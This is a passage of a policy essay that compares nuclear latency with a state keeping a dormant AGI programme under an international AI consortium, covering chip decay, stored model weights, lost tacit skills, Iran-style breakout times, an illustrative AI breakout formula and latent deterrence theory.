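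Market value, however, is a poor guide to the computing capacity a hedging state would have. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working chip becomes almost worthless once powering and cooling it costs more than its computing sells for. A government that had decided to restart an AGI programme would pay the electricity bill anyway. It might build up a reserve cheaply by buying chips that cloud companies no longer wanted. Such a reserve would be slow and expensive to run, and it would need spare machines. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research system, and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to cope with failures.

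### Weights, data and code

A stored model is the item most like plutonium, since it lasts without upkeep and most of the expensive work went into making it. Unlike plutonium, it can be copied at almost no cost, but it loses value relative to other models as they improve. Abecassis and colleagues reported in November 2025 that released open models were more than six months behind closed ones overall, though only about three months behind in certain capabilities. Those gaps were measured in a market where developers kept publishing new models. Under a monopoly, a state's best stored model would fall another month behind for every month the consortium kept improving its own.

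Even without a monopoly, Abecassis and colleagues doubt that open releases would continue. They expect national security agencies to press for restrictions as models become more dangerous. They also point out that open models come with licences, and that Llama's prohibits most military uses. A licence would hardly stop a government that had decided to break a treaty, but it could stop a ministry from lawfully using the model in the years before that decision.

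Most training data is on the public internet, so a state could collect much of it again. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the expensive part is having experts label and annotate examples, and companies usually keep the labelled data private. Ordinary commercial models would give companies a reason to maintain this data during the exclusive period.

Training code also survives as a file, but it has to suit the machines that run it. On the Delta cluster, the component that failed most often was a control processor that Nvidia had only recently introduced. Engineers who had learned to keep an older cluster running would have had to learn a new kind of fault. A team that restarted on chips bought five years after its last large run would probably have to learn many new kinds.

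### Skills that nobody wrote down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make the classic argument about lost weapons skills in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully put into words or equations. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later government would have to reinvent part of the bomb. They say the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons in this limited sense.

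Mackenzie and Spinardi's main evidence is how long it took to copy the first design. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, recounts that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on it. The Soviet case is an imperfect test because much of the effort went into producing plutonium in a country ruined by war.

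MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American designers in the 1990s. The designers used programs of up to a million lines of code to simulate explosions, but insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States had full experience of the work, and many were retiring.

The argument applies better to refined weapons than to crude ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. An American experiment also suggests this. According to Nautilus, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons background to design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper, but they did not have to cast the metal or make the parts fit, which is where tacit skill would matter most.

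### Fogbank

The United States later had to recover a lost weapons skill of its own. To refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, it needed more of a classified material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities.

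The agency recognised the danger in 2000 and planned a new plant, tests at the pilot plant and work on a substitute for Fogbank. But the new plant opened about a year late, the tests stopped for lack of money, and the agency put off the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The agency produced the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late, after spending $69 million on the problem.

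People have drawn different conclusions from this. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that engineers had failed to duplicate the material over several years, while a spokesman denied that the agency had lost crucial skills. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, blames bad management rather than lost expertise. The GAO's account supports part of each view. The agency had lost the knowledge, but it had seven years' warning and wasted much of that time. It also recovered the skill for a fairly small sum, but it could learn from national laboratories and finished warheads, and few dormant AI programmes would have comparable help.

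About $24 million of the $69 million bill went on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby for a year, which included maintaining the technicians' skills while they had no refurbished warheads to assemble. A dormant AI programme would also have to pay its idle experts, and a finance ministry would notice that expense every year.

### Sweden's lapsed programme

Sweden lost its option more gradually. Its defence research institute, FOA, began studying the bomb in 1945, and the military first requested a report a couple of weeks after the attacks on Japan (Physics Today). In 1958 parliament allowed only "protection research", on how to defend the country against nuclear weapons, while the government kept its freedom to decide later. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001), which examined the declassified files, found that FOA had exceeded its limits on a few occasions, such as in 1960, when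 it commissioned detailed plans and costs for making plutonium. AI safety testing would be hard to keep within similar limits, since a team that tests models for dangerous abilities has to learn a good deal about how developers produce them.

Sweden's expertise grew, but the estimated time it needed to build a bomb did not fall much. In 1955 FOA thought Sweden could have its first device within six years if it hurried. A 1962 study put the date at 1972, ten years away, mainly because civilian reactors were behind schedule. By 1965 the estimate was five and a half years from a decision. The 1955 estimate was probably too optimistic, as Jonter acknowledges. Even so, a decade of research had saved little time, because Sweden still lacked a reprocessing plant and enough heavy water free of foreign inspection for its reactor design.

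The civilian programme was supposed to supply these things, but from 1965 its developers planned without regard to military needs. Sweden had planned a reactor at Marviken that would run on Swedish natural uranium. American enriched uranium turned out to be far cheaper, but it came with a right of inspection that ruled out military use. Swedish officials suspected that Washington had cut the price for this reason, but the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission denied it. The civilian developers also had no need for the reprocessing plant, and dropped it after buying the land.

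In 1966 the Swedish government refused the research that the military wanted, and in 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. FOA then moved staff and equipment from weapons work to materials research, and by 1972 it had closed and decontaminated its plutonium laboratory. Many of its researchers turned to disarmament. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, concludes that by the end Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years. He attributes the decision to give up to public opposition, American pressure, the growing norm against proliferation and the conflict with civilian aims. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats disarmament in general as the unmaking of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. Sweden fits this description well, since its physicists were still alive in 1972 but no longer had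 a laboratory, a budget or a common task.

The same could happen to a state that relies on permitted AI work to maintain its option. Companies might, for sound commercial reasons, buy chips that run finished models cheaply but are poor at training new ones. The state's total computing power would then rise while its ability to restart an AGI programme declined.

### Whether AI needs its old experts

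There is some evidence that tacit knowledge matters in AI. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta has struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. One company's difficulties could have many causes, but they suggest that money and hardware are not enough.

AI engineers could practise much more than bomb designers can. A state cannot lawfully set off a small nuclear explosion to keep its staff in practice, whereas an AI team could train small models every week below the consortium's limit. This would preserve most everyday skills, but it would not reproduce the faults that appear only when tens of thousands of chips work on one run for months.

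The strongest reason to expect slower decay is that AI systems now write much of the code at leading laboratories. A former leader could store such a system along with its training code and documents, and later engineers could query it about the methods of the time, which Fogbank's engineers could not do. The American designers' warning about their computer programs may not apply here, since those programs simulated explosions and could not propose a repair or run an experiment.

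It is uncertain how far this would reduce the need for people. The assistant would help only if the consortium let the state keep it, and a capable coding model might be one of the first things inspectors wanted removed. The assistant's training data would include nothing about chips designed later, and its users would need enough experience to notice its mistakes. No one seems to have tested whether newcomers with a stored model could repeat a large run after the original team had dispersed. Until someone does, it would be sensible for a hedging state to keep at least a small group of engineers who have carried out such a run.

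### Companies own most of the capability

A government that planned to restart its programme would first have to obtain the chips from their owners. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *AI Chip Owners* adds that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so one company often owns the machines while another has the model weights and employs the people who know how to train the next version.

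For Washington this is mainly a legal and political problem, because the companies are American. Most other governments are in a weaker position because a data centre on their soil may belong to a foreign company, which could refuse to cooperate or disable its software. Abecassis and colleagues advise bridge powers to minimise their use of foreign-owned computing for a related reason. Europe has some public machines, including the German supercomputer Jupiter, which has about 24,000 GPUs. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

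Private companies can own nuclear as well as AI assets, but AI assets are easier for a country to lose. Japan's electricity companies paid to separate much of the country's plutonium, which has little commercial use outside reactors and which they cannot easily move or sell. AI engineers, by contrast, can emigrate, and a company can redeploy or sell its chips whenever it likes.

Commercial ownership helps a hedging state because customers pay to renew the hardware. Ward-Jackson and McBride similarly say that latent capacity need not sit idle. But once a ban made very large training runs illegal, customers would no longer need them, and a company would have little reason to employ specialists in them or to preserve their methods carefully. A government that wanted to keep the specialists and methods would have to pay for them itself.

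### A bottleneck like fissile material

A sceptic could object that the nuclear comparison fails at its most important point. Every bomb needs fissile material, so scholars can count the plants that produce it and inspectors can monitor them. AI seems to have no such input, since chips are widely available and knowledge spreads easily.

The best candidate is the large computing cluster. Abecassis and colleagues explain that training a model is one concentrated expense, however many people use the result, whereas the cost of running it grows with the number of users and can be spread across countries. They project that the cost of hardware for the leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. Very few organisations can spend that much, and a site of that size needs a power supply that is difficult to hide. Ownership of computing power is also concentrated in five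 companies, which suggests that it is still scarce at this scale.

DeepSeek and Mistral, which Abecassis and colleagues themselves cite, weaken this case because they came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Developers might also link scattered chips over a network. Fortune (2025) quotes a note from the investment firm Yardeni Research about linking idle chips in homes, offices and universities, but the firm could not say how many chips anyone had linked, and it conceded that such networks can be slower. A note for investors is weak evidence that a state could train a frontier model this way.

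A more serious difficulty is that clusters have no equivalent of weapons-grade material. A state gives a warning when it enriches uranium far beyond what its power stations need, but a cluster can start a forbidden run without any such change. Owning a cluster is not suspicious either. Epoch AI finds that the top AI laboratories probably do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so others have a great deal of it.

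Nobody can yet account for AI chips as closely as inspectors account for Japan's plutonium, and even the world total is uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues put it at about 1.4 million H100 equivalents in October 2025, of which the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000. The Decoder's total, published less than three months later, was more than ten times as large. The smaller figure draws on data about AI supercomputers, which leaves out most of the world's AI chips, while the larger one draws on chip sales. Epoch published *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and inference, only in September 2026.

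Building nuclear weapons also took more than fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Manhattan Project physicists expected bomb design to be easy once they had the material, but that Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff. An obstacle can still be the bottleneck when others remain, if getting around it takes far more time and money than the rest of the work.

Clusters meet that test for a state that trains a frontier model from scratch. GATE assumes by default that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is 50 times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for 2023, and one-twentieth of Forethought's limit. Under the lower limit, a state would have to assemble far more computing power than any lawful run required, and the change might be visible. Under Forethought's limit, it could have repeated the largest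 run of early 2025 without breaking the rule.

For a former leader that has kept its model weights, the closest equivalent to fissile material is the weights rather than the cluster, since the state has already done the expensive training and can store the result on a few disks. Its machines would still wear out, and a data centre cannot make new chips the way an enrichment plant makes new material. A programme that stayed dormant for more than a few years would therefore depend on suppliers for replacements.

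## How long a dormant programme would need to restart

Other states would judge a dormant AI programme largely by its breakout time. Iran's breakout time was a central issue in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA).

### How analysts estimate breakout time

Breakout time, in its usual narrow sense, is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. For a country that enriches uranium, it depends on the capacity of its centrifuges, the size of its uranium stock and how far that stock is already enriched, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Inspectors can report much of this, but analysts have to make assumptions about the rest. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) mentions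 how quickly technicians could rearrange the centrifuges, how many would break and how much material they would waste. More than a decade of inspection reports had made the performance of Iran's oldest centrifuge model fairly well known, but its newer models had no such record. Many estimates also assume the worst case.

The results vary a good deal. The Council on Foreign Relations collected five estimates for Iran, published between October 2013 and March 2015, that ranged from 45 days to six months. Changes in Iran's stock during that time may explain some of the difference. But three of the five appeared within five weeks of one another in early 2015, and those still ranged from 45 days to three months.

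The narrow definition leaves out the work of building the weapon, which the International Crisis Group put at a further 6 to 18 months. When the 2015 talks ended, American intelligence agencies estimated that this work would take about a year, but they assumed Iran could do it while enriching the uranium, so their total was also about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 gave six months for the material and about two years for the bomb. A state would probably want more than one weapon, which would take longer, because a single untested bomb is a poor deterrent.

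A short breakout time does not show that a government intends to build a bomb. Iran's fell from about a year to between three and six months after it began exceeding the nuclear deal's limits in 2019, yet the Arms Control Association saw no sign that its leaders had moved towards a weapon. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time at "probably less than one week", but a public American assessment that year still found that Iran was not building a weapon. Since the American and Israeli airstrikes that began in June 2025, inspectors have left and the timeline is unclear.

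### Starting from nothing

A state without enrichment or reprocessing would need much longer. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* reports that countries took an average of six years to demonstrate one of these technologies and ten to produce significant quantities of material. Only seven of the 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuges succeeded. Those seven needed an average of ten years for a first demonstration plant and fifteen for a large one, and Iran needed 21 years to reach the large-scale stage. The centrifuge averages exclude the eleven countries that failed, so they overstate a new entrant's prospects.

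These estimates may also be too long for rich countries. The United States had made little progress on enrichment or reprocessing when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and had a bomb less than four years later. Fuhrmann thinks a highly industrialised state might now build one in under a year if it made the bomb its top priority. The time saved by latency therefore depends on a state's general industrial strength as well as its nuclear plants. A country with many AI engineers but no large cluster might likewise restart its programme sooner than its hardware suggested, if it could buy or borrow the chips.

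### Why the Iran deal aimed at a year

In April 2015 the negotiators agreed on a framework for the deal. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. To achieve this, Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, enrich only with the oldest model and give up most of its enriched uranium.

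*What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces the one-year figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, until recently President Obama's adviser on weapons of mass destruction. Samore said that a year's notice would give the United States "more than enough time to destroy the facility". By October, Secretary of State John Kerry was presenting a year as the official standard, though he spoke only of an "opportunity to respond". The assumption was that a year would be long enough to detect a violation, try new sanctions and, if those failed, use force.

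Chin and Lincy doubted the middle step. They argued that sanctions take more than a year to hurt, so the standard really depended on the threat of an attack. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, a repost of a *Washington Post* opinion article, described the delays in more detail. American agencies might need months to confirm a suspicion. International inspectors might then spend months negotiating for access, and the UN Security Council would need a few more months to agree on sanctions. Iran could also cheat in steps too small to provoke a crisis.

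These objections are strong if the response has to go through the Security Council, but weaker if a government is prepared to act alone. They also treat the end of breakout as the deadline, although Iran might still have needed months to build the weapon. However, the one-year estimate covered only declared sites, and American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The figure was partly a bargaining tool. A State Department official later described breakout to the Congressional Research Service as "a useful metric to help quantify" the American goals, and negotiators could use it to turn a political aim into a number of centrifuges.

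As Iran's engineers gained experience, the number of centrifuges became a less reliable guide to the country's breakout time. Officials said that a return to the deal's limits would have lengthened that time but left it below a year, because the engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. They would have kept that knowledge even if inspectors had confirmed that the machines were gone. This problem is likely to be greater in AI, where better methods can make existing chips far more productive.

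### A formula for AI

A rough equivalent for AI is the time a state needs to prepare plus the time its chips need to do the training. The formula below is an illustration, not an established measure:

T = m + C / (A × n × p × u)

T is the total time and m is the time needed to mobilise people and machines. C is the training compute that a given model required at some reference date, and A is how many times more efficient training has become since then. The state has n chips, each with a top speed of p, and achieves a share u of that speed in practice.

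Suppose that C is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about the largest published estimate for any training run as of September 2025. That is 500 times the limit Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for 2023 and half of Forethought's limit. Suppose also that each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and that the state achieves 40 per cent of this. The table gives the training time alone, without m, after three years in which efficiency stayed the same, or rose threefold or sixfold each year.

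| Chips | No gain (A = 1) | Tripling yearly (A = 27) | Sixfold yearly (A = 216) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 5 days | 16 hours |
| 10,000 | about 4 years | 54 days | 7 days |

A state with 10,000 chips is hardly a threshold state if efficiency does not improve. If efficiency triples each year and the state learns the new methods, the same chips can do the job in under two months.

Mobilising a dormant AI programme is similar to bringing into use the centrifuges that the nuclear deal allowed Iran to keep in storage. A critic of the deal thought it laughable to leave them out of a breakout estimate, but a Brookings blog post replied that installing, balancing and spinning thousands of them would take considerable time. A government that requisitioned chips from several cloud companies would also need time to connect them, adapt its code and assemble a team. If the chips were already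 in one data centre and working together on lawful models, mobilisation (m) might take only days. Some preparation could also happen during training, just as weapon design can happen during enrichment.

The formula leaves out the many experiments developers run before a large training run, and the further training that teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. If this extra work took three times as much computing as the main run, the total would rise from 145 days to about 19 months. A failed run could add months more. If 9 per cent of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, the 145-day run would take about 230 days after five years. A team out of practice would also probably achieve less than 40 per cent of the chips' speed.

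Some states would need less time than the formula gives. For a state that once led in AI and had kept its model weights, T would be little more than m.

### How fast efficiency improves

The efficiency gain is the most uncertain term and affects the answer most. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by placing 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. The paper measures how much capability rises with compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one method at several sizes. It then attributes to better methods the progress at the frontier that extra compute does not explain. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

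Over three years, that range puts A anywhere from 1 to 125,000. If A is 1, 10,000 chips still need four years, but if it is 125,000, the formula gives an absurd 17 minutes, which shows how unreliable a long extrapolation is. Much of the range comes from one Llama generation, which implies a twentyfold gain each year, while the two older generations imply four- or fivefold gains. Ho and colleagues cannot explain the difference. The tripling in the example is cautious by comparison, and is close to an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year.

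Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the source of that 22,000-fold gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, and found that the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten in total. They estimated that other improvements described in the literature contributed less than another factor of ten.

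Most of the rest, in their account, came from two changes that bring greater benefits in larger training runs. One was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other, which contributed much more, was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a stricter one. The largest models in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, so the results for frontier models are extrapolations.

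Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute budgets may explain most past gains in efficiency. If so, a ban on large runs would slow progress outside the consortium, because researchers confined to small runs could not easily discover which methods work well in large ones. The consortium could discover them but would have good reason to keep them secret. For a state with a dormant programme, A would depend on what was leaked or published, and might stay well below the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues measured in an open and competitive market.

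### A fixed target and a moving one

So far C has stood for a fixed capability, such as a model as good as the best of 2025. That capability becomes easier to reach as methods improve. It would be enough for the kind of fallback that Ward-Jackson and McBride propose, since an older model could still run most services.

If a state feared the consortium itself, it would want to match the consortium's current models, which is much harder. Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year if compute had stayed constant. A state that learned every new method but never added compute would therefore fall behind by about 0.25 units a year. After three years the gap would be about 0.75 units, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3.

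The formula gives a similar result. For the state to match the consortium, C would have to be the compute used in the latest run, and A would return to 1 because the consortium already uses the better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the frontier run would be about 69 times larger after three years, and 100,000 chips would need about 27 years to repeat it. Even if the state replaced them all with chips ten times as fast, the run would take almost three years.

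That growth rate comes from companies racing one another, and a consortium with no lawful competitor might choose to go more slowly. If it paused altogether, the two targets would be the same, and every leaked improvement would bring dormant programmes closer to that target. An exclusive consortium that slowed down for safety would therefore also make it easier for others to catch up.

### Detection and response

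Whichever target a state pursued, other countries could stop it only if they could detect the breach and respond in less than T. That time runs from the decision to break out, so a state that hid its preparations would use up part of it before anyone noticed. Fuhrmann likewise argues that the longer a state takes to build a bomb, the more chances its opponents have to prevent it.

In the example without efficiency gains, a state with 100,000 chips would finish training in 145 days, less than half the one-year breakout time that the Iran deal was meant to secure. A process like the one in Derasat's article, with months for each stage, would probably end too late. If training took five days, the other states would not have time for a serious negotiation. They would need a response they had already agreed and prepared, such as cutting off the machines remotely.

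The same calculation can convert a desired warning time into a limit on chips. An agreement would have to limit a state to about 40,000 chips to keep it a full year from repeating the 2025 run, ignoring mobilisation. If training efficiency tripled every year, the limit would fall to about 1,500 after three years. The Iran deal could fix the number of centrifuges for ten years because it also fixed the centrifuge model. Nobody can fix the quality of training methods, so a limit on chips, like MAGIC's compute threshold, would need frequent revision.

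How long detection would take depends on monitoring that does not yet exist. Public benchmark scores would not be enough. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress and found that these scores could reveal it within two to three months, but with false alarms averaging 38 per cent when nothing had changed. Their method also needs published scores, which a secret programme would not supply, and works only after the new models have been trained. Inspectors would need evidence from the data centres during training.

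Even a response that came before T might be too late to prevent much of the harm, because a half-trained model may be quite useful, whereas a state with half the material for a bomb can't build one. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, a model trained with half the compute would be only about 0.12 units weaker, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier. An interrupted run would produce a somewhat weaker model than a run planned for half the compute, but the state would still have most of what it wanted.

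The period after T also differs. Once Iran had enough enriched uranium, other states would still have had some months to act while its engineers built a weapon. But a state could copy a finished AI model to another site within hours, and destroying the original cluster would not remove the copies. The state would still need chips to run the model at scale, which leaves some room for a late response, but far fewer than it had used for fast training.

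## Whether an unbuilt capability deters

A dormant programme might deter other states without ever restarting, if they feared what a restart would bring. General Ivan Kukoč of Yugoslavia tried this kind of deterrence in March 1977. His country had reactors and a small reprocessing plant at a research institute near Belgrade, but no bomb. He announced that Yugoslavia would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and that whether it had to do so "depends least of all on Yugoslavia".

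*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* opens with this episode and develops a theory of when such threats work. To deter an opponent, a state must be able to hurt it or deny it what it wants, and there must be some chance that the state will carry out the threat. The opponent must also believe that it will escape punishment if it holds back. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only with the assurance "if you stop I won't". A state without a bomb can have trouble meeting each of these requirements.

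### Possession, delayed attack and doubt

A state practises what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation when it threatens to acquire nuclear weapons, whether or not it threatens to use them. President Gamal Abdel Nasser declared in 1961 that Egypt would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. A state can punish a rival merely by possessing the weapons, because they make the state dangerous to attack, add to the risk of an accidental launch, and may reduce support for the rival's leaders at home. But this punishment is mild compared with a war. Israel had probably assembled its first bomb by 1967, and Egypt never carried out Nasser's threat.

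Deterrence by delayed attack goes further, because the state threatens to build a bomb during a conflict and then use it. The threat can work despite the delay because governments treat nuclear weapons as a last resort. President Nixon, for example, ordered a nuclear alert over Vietnam in October 1969, about four years after the first American combat troops arrived. Fuhrmann gives the example of China or North Korea starting a crisis with a non-nuclear Japan, which could have nuclear weapons before the crisis ended.

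Deterrence by doubt relies on a rival's fear that the state already has a bomb. In early 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition against Iraq, worried that Iraq might use a nuclear device against his troops. Iraq had begun a crash programme after it invaded Kuwait, and hoped to have its first weapon by April. The doubt did not deter the coalition, which launched its ground war on 24 February and won in four days.

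### Delay, cost and provocation

Delay weakens these threats. An attacker may not think that far ahead. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, thought it imprudent to rely on the "long-sighted wisdom" that weaponless deterrence would require of every government. An attacker that does think ahead may expect to prevent the bomb with sanctions, inducements or air strikes, or to win before the bomb is ready. Fuhrmann says that against an invasion like that of Iraq in 2003, latency would help only a state that was probably within days of a bomb.

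Even a certain punishment deters less if it comes late. The leader who provoked a rival into building a bomb may have left office by the time it is finished. Delay weakens threats to acquire weapons more than threats to use them, because a nuclear attack would be almost as terrible next year as today.

A state that carried out its threat to build nuclear weapons would also hurt itself, because it would have to pay for them, break its treaty commitments and probably endure sanctions. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996, although a few crude bombs would cost far less than a superpower's arsenal. A state can also carry out the threat only once, because governments rarely give up a bomb after building it. Rivals may reasonably conclude that the state would not act on its threat over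 anything minor.

Finally, trying to deter a rival may provoke it. A rival that expects the state to build a bomb may attack first, as happened to Iran in 2025, or build its own. Relying on doubt is especially dangerous because it works only if the state looks like it might already be armed.

### Known plants, high stakes and restraint

Fuhrmann's remedy for the delay in building a bomb is an enrichment or reprocessing plant that rivals know about. Such a plant brings a state closer to a bomb and makes other governments consider that it might build one. In the early 1980s, Belgium could have built a bomb about as fast as Argentina, but only Argentina had an active programme to produce fissile material. Fuhrmann finds no sign that other governments worried about a Belgian bomb at that time. They had considered the possibility earlier, when Belgium was planning and running a reprocessing plant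 that operated from 1966 to 1974.

The plants send a signal partly because a government with no interest in a bomb would be less willing to accept their expense and the foreign pressure they can bring. This reasoning is weaker for commercial plants like those in the Netherlands and Japan, because there are other reasons to build them.

A programme with these plants is also harder to destroy. Brazil's nine sensitive fuel-cycle facilities and six reactors are spread across four of its states. Centrifuges are small enough to move, and an Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge components in his garden before the Gulf War. An attacker must also consider that bombing a working nuclear site may spread radiation.

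A threat to build a bomb is more credible when the stakes are high, because a state in serious danger has more to gain from having one. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, nobody had reason to expect Japan to respond by building nuclear weapons. During the Falklands war, by contrast, American officials wrote that a humiliating defeat would make an Argentine nuclear capability "virtually guaranteed". Britain retook the islands anyway, and Argentina never built a bomb.

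A state can avoid provoking rivals by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepting inspections, and avoiding work on explosives or test sites that would have no civilian purpose. This restraint also supports deterrence by proliferation, since a rival has no reason to hold back if it expects the state to build a bomb anyway. But the more convincingly a state shows that it has no bomb, the less it can deter rivals by leaving them unsure whether it has one.

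The table shows which mechanisms Fuhrmann thinks can work when a state has known plants and the stakes are high. If either condition is missing, he expects all of them to fail.

| Mechanism | Threatened punishment | If the state shows restraint | If it races for the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | Possession of nuclear weapons | Possible | Unlikely |
| Delayed attack | Nuclear attack after a delay | Possible | Possible |
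| Doubt | Nuclear attack, perhaps at once | Unlikely | Possible |

He expects a race for the bomb to carry the greater risk of instability. He also predicts that the political benefits of latency may be small and unreliable even under the best conditions. This prediction is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute with a single case in which latency fails to bring benefits.

### Evidence from rival states

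Several governments have believed in latent deterrence. A secret Brazilian document of 1978 stated that nuclear latency increased the country's bargaining power. In the early 2000s, before North Korea's first nuclear test, its officials showed a visiting American scientist a jar of plutonium and told his group that they had now seen "our deterrent". These cases are evidence of what the latent states hoped for, which is much easier to document than a rival's decision not to attack.

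Fuhrmann also tested the theory statistically, using pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010. He asked whether their foreign policies became more alike after one of them gained an enrichment or reprocessing capability, and measured this by how similarly they voted at the United Nations. He coded whether the latent state was racing for nuclear weapons or showing restraint.

Latent states differ from other states in many ways, so simply comparing their votes would be misleading. Matching and weighting address this by comparing pairs of states in which one gained the capability with similar pairs in which neither did. Difference-in-differences then compares how much voting similarity changed in each group. If similarity rose by ten points among pairs with a newly latent state and by four points among the others, the estimated effect would be six points. This method removes fixed differences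 between the groups, but assumes that both would have followed the same trend without the new capability.

Foreign-policy alignment improved by 8 to 12 per cent when the latent state showed restraint, and the improvement lasted at least six years. Alignment worsened by 10 to 32 per cent when the state raced for weapons. A government might move closer to a rival it had more reason to fear. Henry Kissinger made a similar prediction about the countries around Iran.

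UN votes are useful because nearly every state casts many of them each year, whereas wars between rivals are rare. Researchers can use them to detect gradual changes in relations that a count of wars would miss. However, most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a state can easily change its votes without changing its military plans. Researchers also cannot tell from the votes whether anyone called off an attack, or from a similarity score which of the two rivals changed its position. A latent state that wanted to look peaceful might start to support disarmament resolutions that its rival already backed, and the score would rise even though the rival had conceded nothing.

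A change of government or better relations could also lead a state both to show restraint and to vote more like its rival. Matching on earlier conditions can't fully remove this problem. The coding of restraint is also a problem, because it records what the latent state was doing, while deterrence depends on what its rivals believed. Fuhrmann acknowledges that officials within a single government may disagree about another country's intentions, and he regards his statistics as secondary to his case studies.

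He also reports results closer to military deterrence. Restrained latent states experienced fewer international crises and could deter rivals from building nuclear weapons. States that raced for a bomb deterred conflict far less reliably, and faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack. These findings support the theory better than the votes do, because they concern the behaviour that latent deterrence is supposed to change.

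### Why earlier studies disagreed

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced a data set covering 1939 to 2012, in which 31 countries developed nuclear latency. In a preliminary test on pairs of states from 1945 to 2000, latency was associated with a nearly 40 per cent lower probability of being the target of a militarised dispute, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Fuhrmann and Tkach presented this as a correlation and did not claim to have shown that latency caused the difference.

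Two years later, *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) concluded nearly the opposite, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Mehta and Whitlark found that latency did not make a state less likely to become a target, but did make American economic sanctions more likely. They wrote that "latency by itself provides few security benefits", and expected it to do Iran's security and economy more harm than good.

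Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. A state can face both more sanctions and fewer military threats, so the finding on sanctions does not contradict Fuhrmann and Tkach. The findings on military targeting do conflict, and the definition of latency may matter. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted any state with a working enrichment or reprocessing plant as latent, even if the plant was only a laboratory. Fuhrmann now distinguishes full latency from partial latency, in which laboratory work yields too little material for one bomb, and expects full latency to have the larger effect.

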